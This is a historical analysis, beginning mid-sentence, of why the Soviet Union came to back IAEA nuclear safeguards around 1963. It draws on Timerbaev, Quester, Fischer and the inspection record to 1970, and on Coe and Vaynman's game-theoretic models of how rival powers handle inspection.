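- The safeguards applied to nuclear material in all peaceful activities, and the article did not mention facilities. West Germany had objected to safeguards on facilities as such. The treaty's preamble also endorsed inspection at "strategic points", which later gave governments grounds to limit where inspectors could go.
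- The safeguards also covered activities that a state controlled outside its own territory. This addressed the loophole that Timerbaev saw in West Germany's promise of 1954.

Quester notes that the treaty text left much of the division of work between the IAEA and EURATOM to be settled later. Fischer dates the end of the IAEA's exclusion from most of Western Europe to 1978, ten years after the treaty opened for signature.

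The compromise suggests that Moscow wanted more than to discredit West Germany, because it agreed to a text that Bonn could accept and that left EURATOM in place. If discrediting West Germany had been its only aim, it could have insisted on terms that Bonn was bound to reject and then blamed Bonn for the failure. Moscow remained suspicious, however. Quester explains that it delayed its own ratification until West Germany had signed, because it feared that Bonn would otherwise sign with reservations about the IAEA's inspectors.

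### No inspectors in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union demanded that West Germany accept safeguards but did not accept them itself. Rissanen suggested to Timerbaev that the first American text might have placed the nuclear powers under safeguards too, and that the Americans dropped the idea once they saw that Moscow would not admit inspectors. Timerbaev said he thought he would accept that account. He added that the question concerned only civil plants, since neither power would have allowed inspection of its weapons programme.

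States without nuclear weapons complained about this double standard. In December 1967 the United States and Britain promised to open their civil plants to the IAEA. The Soviet Union dismissed the gesture as publicity and did not match it. Quester agreed with Moscow's reasoning, because a state with a large weapons programme has no need to divert material secretly from a power station. But he argued that a similar Soviet offer might have won over hesitant governments. He thought the Soviets refused because they had long associated inspection with espionage.

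Moscow announced in June 1982 that it would place some of its civil plants under safeguards. It signed an agreement with the IAEA on 21 February 1985, and the agreement entered into force on 10 June 1985, almost exactly 22 years after the Soviet vote for safeguards on large reactors. The agreement was a voluntary offer, in which the state decides which plants the agency may choose from, so it gave the agency no general right to inspect the Soviet nuclear industry.

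Timerbaev did not think the voluntary offers were very important. By 2007 the agency was inspecting only about ten plants under the offers of all the nuclear powers combined. It had once been interested in the fast breeder reactor at Beloyarsk in the Urals, but by his account it did not know how to safeguard such a reactor and did not want to spend the money.

For 22 years, the Soviet Union supported third-party inspection while refusing inspection at home. This is what one would expect of a government that worried about other countries' bombs. A simple wish to please Washington explains this less well, because opening a few civil reactors to inspection would have been an easy way to do so, and the United States had already opened some of its own in 1962.

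### Pressure on India and other friendly states

The Soviet Union helped India resist safeguards before 1963, but by 1968 it was urging India to join a treaty that would place safeguards on all Indian nuclear plants. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memo to the Soviet Ambassador to India* (1968) contains instructions for an urgent meeting in Delhi with two leaders of the Indian Communist Party, Rao and Dange. Moscow sent the instructions after the UN General Assembly resumed its debate on the treaty on 24 April.

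The ambassador was to say that West Germany, Japan, Israel, Italy, Canada, South Africa, Sweden, Brazil, India and others were ready or almost ready to start making nuclear weapons. If more capitalist countries joined the arms race, the capitalist side's nuclear strength would probably grow faster than the Warsaw Pact's over the next ten to fifteen years. India's neighbours might also acquire the bomb if there were no treaty. Under the treaty, India would get help with civil nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers would promise to act through the Security Council if anyone threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons.

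In the instructions, Moscow called the "revanchist circles of West Germany" and "the group of Mao Zedong" the treaty's worst opponents, and presented the treaty as a way to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. It said little about inspection, which the ambassador was to mention only as a question on which the United States "had to concede", not as something India would have to accept. Moscow evidently knew that inspection would not make the treaty more attractive to India.

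The document is imperfect evidence of Soviet motives. It was written to show an ambassador how to persuade foreign Communists, who would have welcomed an argument about the strength of the capitalist camp whether or not it drove Soviet policy. The Russian Foreign Ministry also chose it for a 2020 volume marking the treaty's fiftieth anniversary. Still, the argument about relative strength made sense for Moscow. Several of the most likely new nuclear states were American allies, while the Soviet Union could stop its own allies from building bombs with or without a treaty.

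Moscow also used its influence in ways that did not hurt West Germany and sometimes annoyed friendly governments. Quester reports that it pressed almost all the Arab states receiving its aid to sign the treaty in July 1968, although Israel had not signed, and that it apparently warned Romania to stop criticising the treaty. Soviet spokesmen rejected complaints that inspection would be too costly or intrusive, and made clear that Cuba and Egypt would have to admit IAEA inspectors if they wanted Soviet reactors.

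India was a partial exception. Soviet arms control experts told Western colleagues that they favoured strict treatment of any country that moved towards a nuclear explosion, but they became vague about India, which faced China across the Himalayas. They were not vague in the same way about Brazil or Israel. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it carried out a nuclear test in 1974. Quester had thought that both superpowers were becoming resigned to such a test.

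### The explanations compared

The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Timing" means when Soviet policy would have changed, and "exemptions" means whom Moscow would have left out.

| Explanation | Timing | Targets | Exemptions | Fit with Soviet conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a West German bomb | From 1957 or 1958 | West Germany above all | The Soviet Union | Good on targets and exemptions, poor on timing |
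| Wish to discredit West Germany | Whenever useful | West Germany, with no compromise | The Soviet Union | Fits the speeches, but not the deal of 1968 or the pressure on Arab states |
| Concern about Japan | About 1963, as its first large reactor went up | Japan | The Soviet Union | Good on timing, but Soviet speeches in Vienna did not single out Japan |
| Regret over aid to China | 1959 or 1960 | Buyers of Soviet plants | The Soviet Union | Fits later terms for Cuba and Egypt, but not the timing or the focus on West Germany |
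| Thaw after the Cuban missile crisis | After October 1962 | None in particular | Few, since a gesture at home was cheap | Good on timing, poor on targets and exemptions |
| General wish for fewer nuclear states | Gradual | All non-nuclear states, including India | The Soviet Union | Fairly good on targets, weak on timing |

The column on exemptions helps less than it seems to in distinguishing between the explanations. Almost any government would rather have other countries inspected than be inspected itself, so the Soviet Union's exemption of itself fits five of the six explanations. It counts against the thaw explanation only if one thinks of the thaw as a wish to make friendly gestures.

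The explanations differ more clearly on when Soviet policy should have changed and whom Moscow should have wanted to inspect, and no single explanation accounts well for both. Fear of West Germany explains whom Moscow wanted to inspect, but it predicts a change five years before the actual one. The thaw fits the date but does not explain why Soviet diplomats spent more than a year arguing about EURATOM.

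### Why the change came in 1963 and not in 1958

In 1958 Moscow had reason to fear a West German bomb. But after the American agreement with EURATOM, stronger IAEA rules would have applied in Japan and India but not in West Germany. The Soviet Union therefore had more to gain by siding with India and other critics of safeguards, which at least earned it their goodwill.

IAEA inspectors could enter West Germany only if the United States pressed its ally to admit them, as it eventually did in 1967. This had little chance of happening in 1958. The Eisenhower administration saw EURATOM as a way to bind West Germany to its neighbours, and the United States abstained on the Irish resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union supported. Quester notes that the Soviet Union had proposed its own ban as early as 1957. The Soviet Union therefore wanted to limit the number of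 nuclear states long before it wanted inspectors, but it had no partner in this effort.

Kennedy was more willing to act. His government voted for the Irish resolution in 1961, and McDonnell reports that American and Soviet officials began to sound each other out on a treaty in the spring of 1962. Gromyko's opening proposal would have kept nuclear weapons out of both East and West Germany. The proposal shows that Moscow was already linking such a treaty to West Germany a year before the vote in Vienna. But Emelyanov still attacked safeguards that September, so the prospect of a treaty was not enough by itself to change the Soviet position on them.

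The missile crisis came a month later. Quester thinks Kennedy's strong reaction to nuclear weapons in Cuba gave Moscow more reason to expect that he would back a formal ban. The crisis also made both governments more willing to deal with each other. For the first time, the Soviet Union had some reason to think that helping to build the IAEA's system might one day bring inspectors to West Germany.

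Moscow also had less and less to lose by changing sides. As its quarrel with China came into the open, it had less reason to avoid agreement with Washington. Moscow had won India's goodwill partly by opposing safeguards, but India was negotiating to buy power reactors from the United States and Canada. Fischer suggests that these negotiations may be why India did not object to extending safeguards to large reactors. If India was no longer fighting the extension outright, Moscow gained less by fighting it on India's behalf.

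The explanation that fits best therefore combines a long-standing fear of West Germany, which gave Moscow a use for inspection, with the thaw after the missile crisis, which made that use seem attainable. Moscow also had less to lose by changing its position because it had broken with China and Indian opposition had softened. A wider interest in limiting the number of nuclear states helps explain why Moscow later pressed countries that had nothing to do with West Germany.

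A simpler explanation may be that Moscow cast its vote in June 1963 as a friendly gesture before the test ban talks and only later found a use for it against West Germany. This would explain why Soviet delegates did not mention safeguards at the Conference that September and why the Soviet draft of 1965 left out inspection. McDonnell also cites the historian Hal Brands, who argues that Khrushchev softened his opposition to the Multilateral Force in March 1963, although Gromyko failed to tell the Americans. If Brands is right, Khrushchev may have cared less about West Germany that spring than Timerbaev remembered, and more about an agreement with Washington.

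The main reasons to prefer the combined explanation are Gromyko's 1962 proposal, Timerbaev's testimony and Soviet diplomats' persistent pursuit of inspection in West Germany from 1966. They make it only somewhat more likely than the rival explanation.

The instructions Emelyanov received before the vote, or the minutes of the party leadership's discussion of them, could show whether the combined explanation is right. If they justified the vote only as a gesture to Washington and did not mention West Germany, the explanation would be wrong about the motive. If a Soviet ministry had already won approval for the change before October 1962, the explanation would be wrong about the missile crisis's role, and Emelyanov's speech that September would need a different explanation.

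## How far the inspections became credible

Deterring a government from diverting plutonium took more than votes in Vienna. States had to admit inspectors, the inspectors had to cover enough of the world's plants and notice missing material, and governments had to expect a penalty if caught. Between 1964 and 1970, many more states admitted inspectors, and the inspectors got better at measuring plutonium. Their coverage still had large gaps, and nobody had tested the penalties.

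### States and plants under safeguards

In June 1964, 11 states had plants that were under IAEA safeguards or about to be. About 36 reactors were involved, though this total is less certain than the number of states. The IAEA's annual report described 23 of them, and four new agreements were about to add others. By June 1970, according to the IAEA (1970), the Board had approved 44 agreements involving 32 states. The agreements covered 68 reactors used mainly for research, 10 nuclear power stations and four plants that made or reprocessed fuel.

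| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with agreements | 11 (June 1964) | 32 (June 1970) | 19% |
| Reactors of all kinds | about 36 (June 1964) | 78 (June 1970) | 14% |
| Safeguards budget | $354,000 (1965) | $1,272,000 (1970) | 29% |
| Inspections | 64 (year to June 1969) | 139 (year to June 1970) | 117% |

The budget figure for 1965 is also less certain than the one for 1970. Even after this growth, safeguards cost only about 11 per cent of what the agency charged its members for 1970. The number of inspectors this money paid for is unclear. The agency had 354 professional staff in June 1970, but most worked on other things, such as reactor safety and technical assistance.

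Most of the reactors were too small to matter much. Of the 68 research reactors, 48 produced less than 3 MW(th), and the first rules exempted reactors below that size. Only three reached 25 MW(th), enough for a reactor burning natural uranium to make a weapon's worth of plutonium in a year, and Taiwan had yet to obtain one of those three from Canada. The 68 research reactors had a combined capacity of about 280 MW(th), whereas the ten power stations had a combined electrical output of about 2,900 megawatts, which implies roughly 9,000 to 12,000 MW(th).

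The power stations therefore accounted for about 97 per cent of the heat and nearly all the plutonium that the reactors could make. All of them exceeded the old limit of 100 MW(th), so the agency had procedures for inspecting them only because of the extension the Board approved in June 1963. Seven of the ten were under safeguards or coming under them in mid-1970. Agreements also covered the other three, which had not yet reached that stage.

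At the end of 1969 the agency had 824 kg of plutonium under safeguards, enough for about a hundred weapons. In 1965 Director General Eklund had told the UN General Assembly that the world's power reactors would be making about 8,000 kg a year by 1970 (*1381st Plenary Meeting*). The two figures are only roughly comparable, because his was a forecast of yearly output and the 824 kg was a stock, but they suggest that the inspectors were accounting for a small part of the world's civil plutonium.

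The gaps were also in important places. None of the 44 agreements covered a plant in a Warsaw Pact or EURATOM country. The United States and Britain had opened a few plants of their own choosing, and the other nuclear powers had opened none. India's only plant on the list was the American-supplied power station at Tarapur, under an agreement that had not yet entered into force. Israel's only listed plant was a 5 MW(th) research reactor, while its larger reactor at Dimona, built with French help, was outside the system. Only Mexico had put all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

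Agreements could also lapse. Norway had one of the first reactors the agency inspected, but it had no agreement on the 1970 list. Sweden had none on the list either, although Eklund had told the United Nations in 1965 that a Swedish power station would come under the agency's control.

### The transfer of American safeguards in Japan

Much of the growth came from plants that American inspectors had already been checking. The agreement for Japan set the pattern. Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed it on 23 September 1963, and it entered into force on 1 November for four years. Japan's promises to Washington remained in place, but IAEA inspectors took over checking that Japan kept them.

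The agreement covered two medium-sized reactors and the nuclear material in them, along with 11 small reactors and critical assemblies (experimental stacks of fuel that produce almost no heat). The first inspection took place in May 1964. Until then, the agency had safeguarded only reactors of very low power, apart from those the United States had volunteered. One of the two medium-sized reactors was probably the Japan Power Demonstration Reactor, which had a capacity of 46.7 MW(th). As a rule of thumb, a natural-uranium reactor of that size could make up to 15 kg of plutonium a year, nearly enough for two weapons, but this one burned enriched fuel and would have made less.

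In June 1964 the Board approved similar transfers for Austria, Greece, Norway and the Philippines. These agreements covered everything the United States supplied under its agreement with each country, rather than a list of particular plants. They also covered plutonium made with those supplies, even if it went back to the United States. New American reactors and fuel would therefore come under safeguards without a new negotiation each time.

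Eklund expected the method to spread quickly. In 1965 he counted 60 to 70 bilateral agreements on nuclear aid and said that, for a third of them, states had transferred safeguards to the agency or were doing so. He hoped that three-quarters of the rest would follow within a few years, bringing the total to between 50 and 58 transfers. In June 1970 there were 26. Some bilateral agreements had probably expired by then, but the shortfall is large.

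Japan was the agency's biggest success. In 1970 it had 26 of the 78 reactors under safeguards, including four of the ten power stations. It was also one of the few countries that had both the industry to build a bomb and full-scale international inspections. But Japan had wanted IAEA safeguards since 1959, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how a reluctant state would behave.

A transfer mostly replaced an American inspector with an international one, and did not necessarily mean that more plants were inspected. The change gave other governments more reason to believe the results. A Soviet official, for example, had little reason to trust an American report that an American ally had diverted nothing. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, added that the agency can visit places that would be closed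 to American officials, because governments generally don't see it as serving one state's interests.

### West Valley and the measurement of plutonium

At a reactor, an inspector can count fuel elements and check the operating records. A reprocessing plant is much harder to inspect, because its operators chop up and dissolve the fuel, and the plutonium moves through pipes and tanks behind thick concrete. In 1959 Emelyanov wanted most of the control to be at such plants. The agency first tried inspecting one in 1967, at Nuclear Fuel Services' commercial plant in West Valley, New York.

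The fuel came from the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which the United States had voluntarily placed under safeguards. Yankee had a capacity of 600 MW(th) and, according to the IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards*, made about 100 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 12 weapons. That is about half the amount given by the rule of thumb for natural uranium, as expected for a reactor that burns enriched fuel and sometimes shuts down.

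B. W. Sharpe, an IAEA official, explained in *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y.* (1968) that the inspectors in the trial wanted independently verified figures for the material that went in, the product that came out and the known losses in waste. They also watched to make sure that all the used fuel entered the process and that no plutonium left by an unofficial route. They stayed from 27 July to 23 September, and the plant began work on the safeguarded fuel on 8 August. The IAEA put the team at eleven people of nine nationalities, while Downing (1968), in *International Inspections in the U. S.*, gave the American count of ten.

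In practice the verification was less independent than Sharpe's aims suggest. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, recalled that inspectors at West Valley mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down their own readings from the operator's instruments. Because the plant was already running, the inspectors had been unable to review its design before construction or ask for equipment of their own. Ehinger and Johnson date the first inspection to 1969, which was actually the year of the second, but their description fits the simple methods of the time.

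Readings from the operator's instruments can help inspectors catch a clerk who alters the books, but they are much less useful if a government has tampered with the instruments. Even if the books at West Valley had balanced to within, say, 0.3 per cent of the plutonium, that would have shown mainly that the operator's measurements were consistent. The United States also had no reason to cheat, since it had plenty of plutonium from its military reactors. West Valley was good training for inspectors, but it was a poor test of whether they could catch a determined state.

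Inspectors at a reprocessing plant draw up a material balance, as they do at a reactor, comparing the plutonium that should be there with the amount they measure. The two almost never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and a little plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks. Inspectors can raise an alarm only if the gap is larger than those errors would explain. The errors tend to grow with the amount of material, so the same percentage error can hide more plutonium in a larger plant.

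By 1970 American researchers had reported better results to the IAEA. At a reprocessing plant in the United States, inspectors who drew up their own balance could detect a loss of 1.2 per cent of the plutonium passing through. The table applies that percentage to plants of different sizes, using Ehinger and Johnson's figures for a later German plant, where 30 tonnes of fuel contained about 300 kg of plutonium.

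| Plutonium processed in a year | 1.2 per cent of it | Equivalent in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg (Yankee's fuel) | 1.2 kg | about a seventh |
| 300 kg (30 tonnes of fuel) | 3.6 kg | just under half |
| 1,000 kg (100 tonnes of fuel) | 12 kg | one and a half |
| 8,000 kg (800 tonnes of fuel) | 96 kg | twelve |

At this level of accuracy, a balance could reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from a plant that handled less than about 670 kg a year. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly found 25 years later that conventional accounting could not be relied on to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that processed much more than 100 tonnes of fuel. It also pointed out that a state could take the same amount more slowly. The method was therefore adequate for the plants the agency inspected in 1970 but would become less adequate as the industry grew.

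Judging the inspections by accounting alone would be too harsh, because inspectors also had seals, cameras and checks of a plant's design. These could close off some ways of removing plutonium, although the Office of Technology Assessment found their effect very hard to quantify. The agency was also making progress with its own instruments. At DR-3, a 10 MW(th) research reactor in Denmark, it sealed devices that recorded the reactor's total heat output over a year. The operator's figure differed from the devices' reading by less than 1 per cent. In a reactor burning natural uranium, an error of that size would correspond to only about 33 g of plutonium.

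In Britain the agency developed a way to check stored plutonium with a portable gamma-ray detector, and British experts were helping it install cameras at the Bradwell power station. These methods let inspectors test an operator's claims for themselves, which they had hardly been able to do at West Valley.

### Notice, refusals and penalties

The agency's 1961 rules for its inspectorate also protected the states being inspected. A state normally received at least a week's notice of a routine visit. It could refuse an inspector whom the Director General proposed, and he then had to find someone else. A state could use this right to exclude nationals of a rival country, or to delay an inspection by refusing one name after another.

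Giving operators a week's notice of an inspection did little to weaken the accounting for nuclear material. An operator who had removed plutonium months earlier could not easily replace it in seven days. Notice was more useful to an operator who was secretly putting his own uranium into a safeguarded reactor, since he could take it out before the inspectors arrived. He would have run a greater risk of being caught at large reactors, where the rules allowed inspectors access at all times.

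The greater weakness was that inspectors checked only the sites the agreement covered. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it emerged in 1991 that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it near its declared nuclear sites, while IAEA inspectors were checking only what Iraq had declared.

Fischer counted only two occasions in the IAEA's first forty years when it became clear that a state had broken its safeguards obligations, first in Iraq and then in North Korea. The absence of proven violations in the 1960s could mean that inspections deterred states from diverting material. It could also mean that states with military plans pursued them outside safeguarded plants, as India did, or that inspectors missed violations.

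If inspectors had found a diversion, the agency could have done little beyond ending its own assistance and referring the case to the Security Council. The United States had a more practical threat against countries that had accepted IAEA inspectors on American reactors. Most American power reactors abroad ran on enriched uranium, which then came mainly from the United States, so Washington could stop a reactor by withholding fuel.

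### American transfers and Soviet support

The agency also had plants to inspect mainly because of the United States. Of the 44 agreements in force or approved in June 1970, 22 transferred American bilateral safeguards to the agency. Britain and Canada accounted for four more transfers. None concerned plants supplied by the Soviet Union. Judging by their designs, six of the ten power stations were American exports, and a seventh was Yankee.

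The American policy predated the Soviet change. The United States had opened four of its own reactors to the agency in 1962, when Emelyanov was still attacking safeguards. The Board approved the Japanese transfer in June 1963, at the same meetings where the Soviet Union changed its vote. Negotiators must have drafted the transfer agreement before then, so the Soviet vote cannot have caused it.

American leverage explains why the buyers agreed. A country that wanted an American reactor had to accept safeguards anyway, and transferring them to the agency changed only who carried them out. India is the clearest case. It had fought the agency's safeguards since the 1950s, but it accepted them on the reactors at Tarapur, which it had been negotiating to buy before the Soviet change. Its other reactors stayed outside the system, including CIRUS, which Canada had supplied and which ran with American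 heavy water. American help therefore brought in inspectors only where Washington had made inspection a condition.

Soviet support could also have affected acceptance by reassuring Britain. In 1959 British officials had worried that their own safeguards policy would not survive if Moscow sold nuclear material without conditions. In September 1963, three months after the Soviet vote, Britain and Japan told the agency that they were ready to discuss transferring safeguards on the British-built power station at Tokai. The timing fits this explanation, but the two governments might well have acted then anyway, because the station was due to start up in 1965 and the extension had just allowed the agency to inspect a reactor of that size.

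The Soviet contribution is easier to see in the technical work. In 1969 and 1970 Soviet institutes held five of the agency's fifteen research contracts on safeguards, more than any other country, and did three of them for free. One group was developing portable equipment to measure plutonium in the liquid waste of reprocessing plants, because an operator could otherwise use that waste to conceal a loss. The Soviet government, which had tried to shelve the safeguards division in 1958, was now giving practical help with inspection.

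The agreements of 1970 suggest what each cause would have produced alone. Thirteen of the 32 states, including India, Israel, South Africa and South Korea, were on the list only because the United States had transferred its safeguards to the agency. If the Soviet Union had changed its position but the United States had kept its bilateral safeguards, the agency would have relied mainly on its own projects, where the largest reactor was Japan's JRR-3, at 10 MW(th). Britain and Canada might have added a few larger plants, though they would have had less reason to hand over their safeguards if Washington had not. The agency's rules would probably have been widely accepted but would have covered very little plutonium.

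Even if Moscow had remained hostile when the United States transferred its safeguards to the IAEA, mostly the same plants would probably have been under inspection in 1970. The Western majority had passed the first rules over Soviet opposition and could have passed the extension too. More non-aligned states might have refused inspectors or sought uninspected reactors from Moscow, but most of the plants were in countries that bought from the United States and would still have needed its fuel.

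Had the Soviet Union stayed hostile, it would hardly have agreed later to make IAEA safeguards compulsory under the NPT, and the agency would have remained mostly an inspector of Western exports. In December 1969, when the UN General Assembly discussed the agency's annual report, most of the delegations that spoke considered it the right body to verify the treaty. The agency's experience with American transfers made that plausible, but it could inspect West Germany and the rest of EURATOM only because Moscow and Washington both wanted it to.

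## Theories of when rival powers support inspection

In the 1960s Washington and Moscow agreed to send inspectors to other countries but could agree on almost no inspection of each other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built formal models of both situations, one of rival powers jointly restraining other states and one of a state deciding whether to let a rival inspect it.

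### Rivals who restrain other states

The model of joint restraint in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) is a game between two superpowers and many states without nuclear weapons. Each non-nuclear state chooses whether to comply with a ban on acquiring these weapons. Each superpower chooses whether to enforce the ban, even against its friends, or to let some of them have the bomb.

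Scholars had usually explained the NPT either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal treaty on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which other states gave up the bomb in return for civil nuclear help and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman combined the two. In their account, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers, so they comply willingly as long as others do too. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have the means to coerce those few but not everyone.

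A superpower will therefore enforce the ban if the benefit of preventing the spread of weapons outweighs its share of the burden, and if it expects its rival to do its part. Reviewer Julia Macdonald explains that colluding also protects each superpower from exploitation by the other (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). If the United States denied nuclear weapons to its allies while the Soviet Union supplied them to its own, the United States would bear the burden of the policy and end up weaker.

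Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting chosen clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became more troublesome allies. Coe and Vaynman draw on documents about how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT, and on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off.

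### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom limit their own weapons, even when an arms race costs both of them money, because inspectors checking for cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why such limits are rare, because enough inspectors could catch it.

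The game has two players, a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. In each round, the rival can take costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or it can offer to settle their disputes. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It then decides in secret whether to work on new weapons. The work costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the work fails, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the state has admitted inspectors. Under a deal, the rival rewards the state for not arming and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating.

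The state will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the total value the deal saves the two sides, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the rival caught and punished it, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future gains. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose, because the rival finds out either when the weapons appear or when it detects a failed attempt. The greater the temptation to cheat, the higher τ must be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

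If spies and satellites can meet the requirement, the two sides need no inspectors. Otherwise the state has to let inspectors in, and a security requirement sets a maximum for τ. Above that maximum, inspectors would reveal so much that their government would gain more from attacking or out-arming the state than from keeping the deal. Inspection works only if the minimum τ is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors would expose nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can inspect each other, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for even one of them.

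The historical cases fit this well. The naval treaties of Washington and London between the world wars limited large warships without inspection, because such ships took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch quickly from civil to military production. Britain refused to admit inspectors, and in 1932 the Admiralty warned that they might discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen.

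Iraq is a more extreme case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

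### An example with invented numbers

The two models can produce opposite results for the same pair of powers. This example uses only invented numbers and reduces each model to a single year.

Suppose two rival powers consider a limit on their weapons that would save each 10. A power that cheats gets 25 if its rival does not notice and nothing if it does. Each side's own intelligence would detect cheating 30 per cent of the time. Inspectors could raise that figure, but for every ten percentage points they added, their government would gain military information worth 4 if it abandoned the deal and used it.

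| Chance of catching a cheat | Expected gain from cheating | Gain from using the inspectors' information | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no inspectors) | 17.5 | 0 | Cheating pays |
| 50% | 12.5 | 8 | Cheating pays |
| 60% | 10 | 12 | Using the information pays |
| 70% | 7.5 | 16 | Using the information pays |

The deal can last only if neither the gain from cheating nor the gain from breaking the deal exceeds 10. Cheating is worthwhile below 60 per cent, and above 55 per cent the inspecting power does better by breaking the deal. Mutual inspection therefore fails at every level, even though both powers would be better off with an honest limit.

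Now suppose the same two powers are considering inspection of ten other states, but not of themselves. Without inspection, four of the ten would build the bomb, two because they are determined to have it and two because the others have it. Each power would lose 5 for every new nuclear state, or 20 in all. With inspection, eight states comply willingly. Each power has to press the remaining two, and loses 6 per state through aid, threats and lost goodwill, or 12 in all. Inspection therefore leaves each power 8 better off.

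A power that stopped pressing one of the two states would be better off by 6. But if its rival then gave up too and all four states built the bomb, it would lose 20 instead of 12, so it has reason to continue. The agreement depends on most states complying willingly. If all four were determined to have the bomb, each power would lose 24 by pressing them, so both would do better to let them build it and lose 20.

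### The summer of 1963

Washington and Moscow were discussing both kinds of inspection in 1963. In the test ban talks, they had accepted in principle that inspectors might have to check for underground explosions, because instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake. Washington wanted more inspections than Moscow would allow. According to a paper written that year for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman cite, Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for an American missile strike. The treaty signed that August did not ban underground tests.

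In June, however, the Soviet Union had voted for inspections of large reactors in other countries, which would not bring inspectors near Soviet missiles. It had already made the same distinction in 1959, when it accepted inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, which covered stations on a continent where it had no military secrets. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union objected more to what inspectors might see on its territory than to inspection itself.

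The trade-off also helps explain why states such as Japan could accept the agency's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into weapons. Weapons work is small and quick, and a state could do it on almost any military base. Reactors and reprocessing plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going everywhere, and inspectors at a civilian company's power station learn little about the country's defences.

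The collusion model fits 1963 less closely. Moscow did accept friction with friendly governments in Delhi and Cairo, which disliked safeguards. Quester pointed out that Moscow could have behaved like France, which hoped that nuclear weapons would not spread but left others to take the blame for stopping them. According to the model, Moscow did not do this because Washington would not go on restraining its allies alone.

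The collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe was clearly at work in the treaty talks of 1967, but in June 1963 the two powers had at most begun to move towards it. The 1963 rules did not coerce anyone, Washington was still promoting a NATO nuclear fleet, and there is no record of a private bargain behind the Soviet vote. Quester reports that Moscow also rebuffed American suggestions of joint military action to stop China's weapons programme.

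The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald, also disputes the cause. He argues that Moscow worried about Germany all along, much more than about China, and that the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other. The Soviet Union still had fewer weapons in 1964, so full equality cannot explain the vote, but mutual vulnerability could, since the Cuban missile crisis had just made it obvious. Nuti's account also better fits what Soviet diplomats demanded in the following years.

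### Ministries, timing and India

Both models assume that a government has a single set of aims. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet Foreign Ministry and the atomic ministry wanted different things, so the Soviet position could have changed because one ministry won the argument, without any change in the dangers abroad.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disagreements matter only because inspection carries risks. If it were safe, a government could accept whatever inspection its most suspicious officials demanded. Yet one of their cases suggests that these disagreements can change how a government judges the risk. Before the 1987 treaty that eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles, Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, and they then judged inspection to be much safer than they had before.

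The models are also better at explaining whether an agreement is possible than when it will come. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises Vaynman's later work on timing, a 2026 book arguing that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or unrest, can open the way to arms control. This does little to explain the Soviet turn in June 1963, because Khrushchev and Kennedy were both already in power when Emelyanov attacked safeguards the previous September. It may better explain the treaty talks, which began after Khrushchev's fall.

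India is the hardest case for the collusion model, in which a state either complies willingly or gives way to pressure. India accepted inspectors at Tarapur but refused to sign the NPT, so it did neither, and the superpowers did not press it consistently. According to research by Balazs Szalontai, cited by Nuti, Indian criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow in 1967 and 1968, partly because it might encourage West Germany to resist too. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one would risk a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's test of a nuclear device in 1974.

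This supports the view that West Germany was the main Soviet target, and suggests that Moscow wanted to stop particular countries more than it wanted a general rule. The model could allow for this by assuming that each new nuclear state would harm each superpower to a different degree, but it would then predict less about which states the two would agree to restrain.

### The agency's benefits and American pressure

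Roehrlich's archival history gives the IAEA a larger role than either model does. Along with inspection, the agency offered training, equipment and scientific contacts, which gave states a reason to take part before there was a treaty to enforce.

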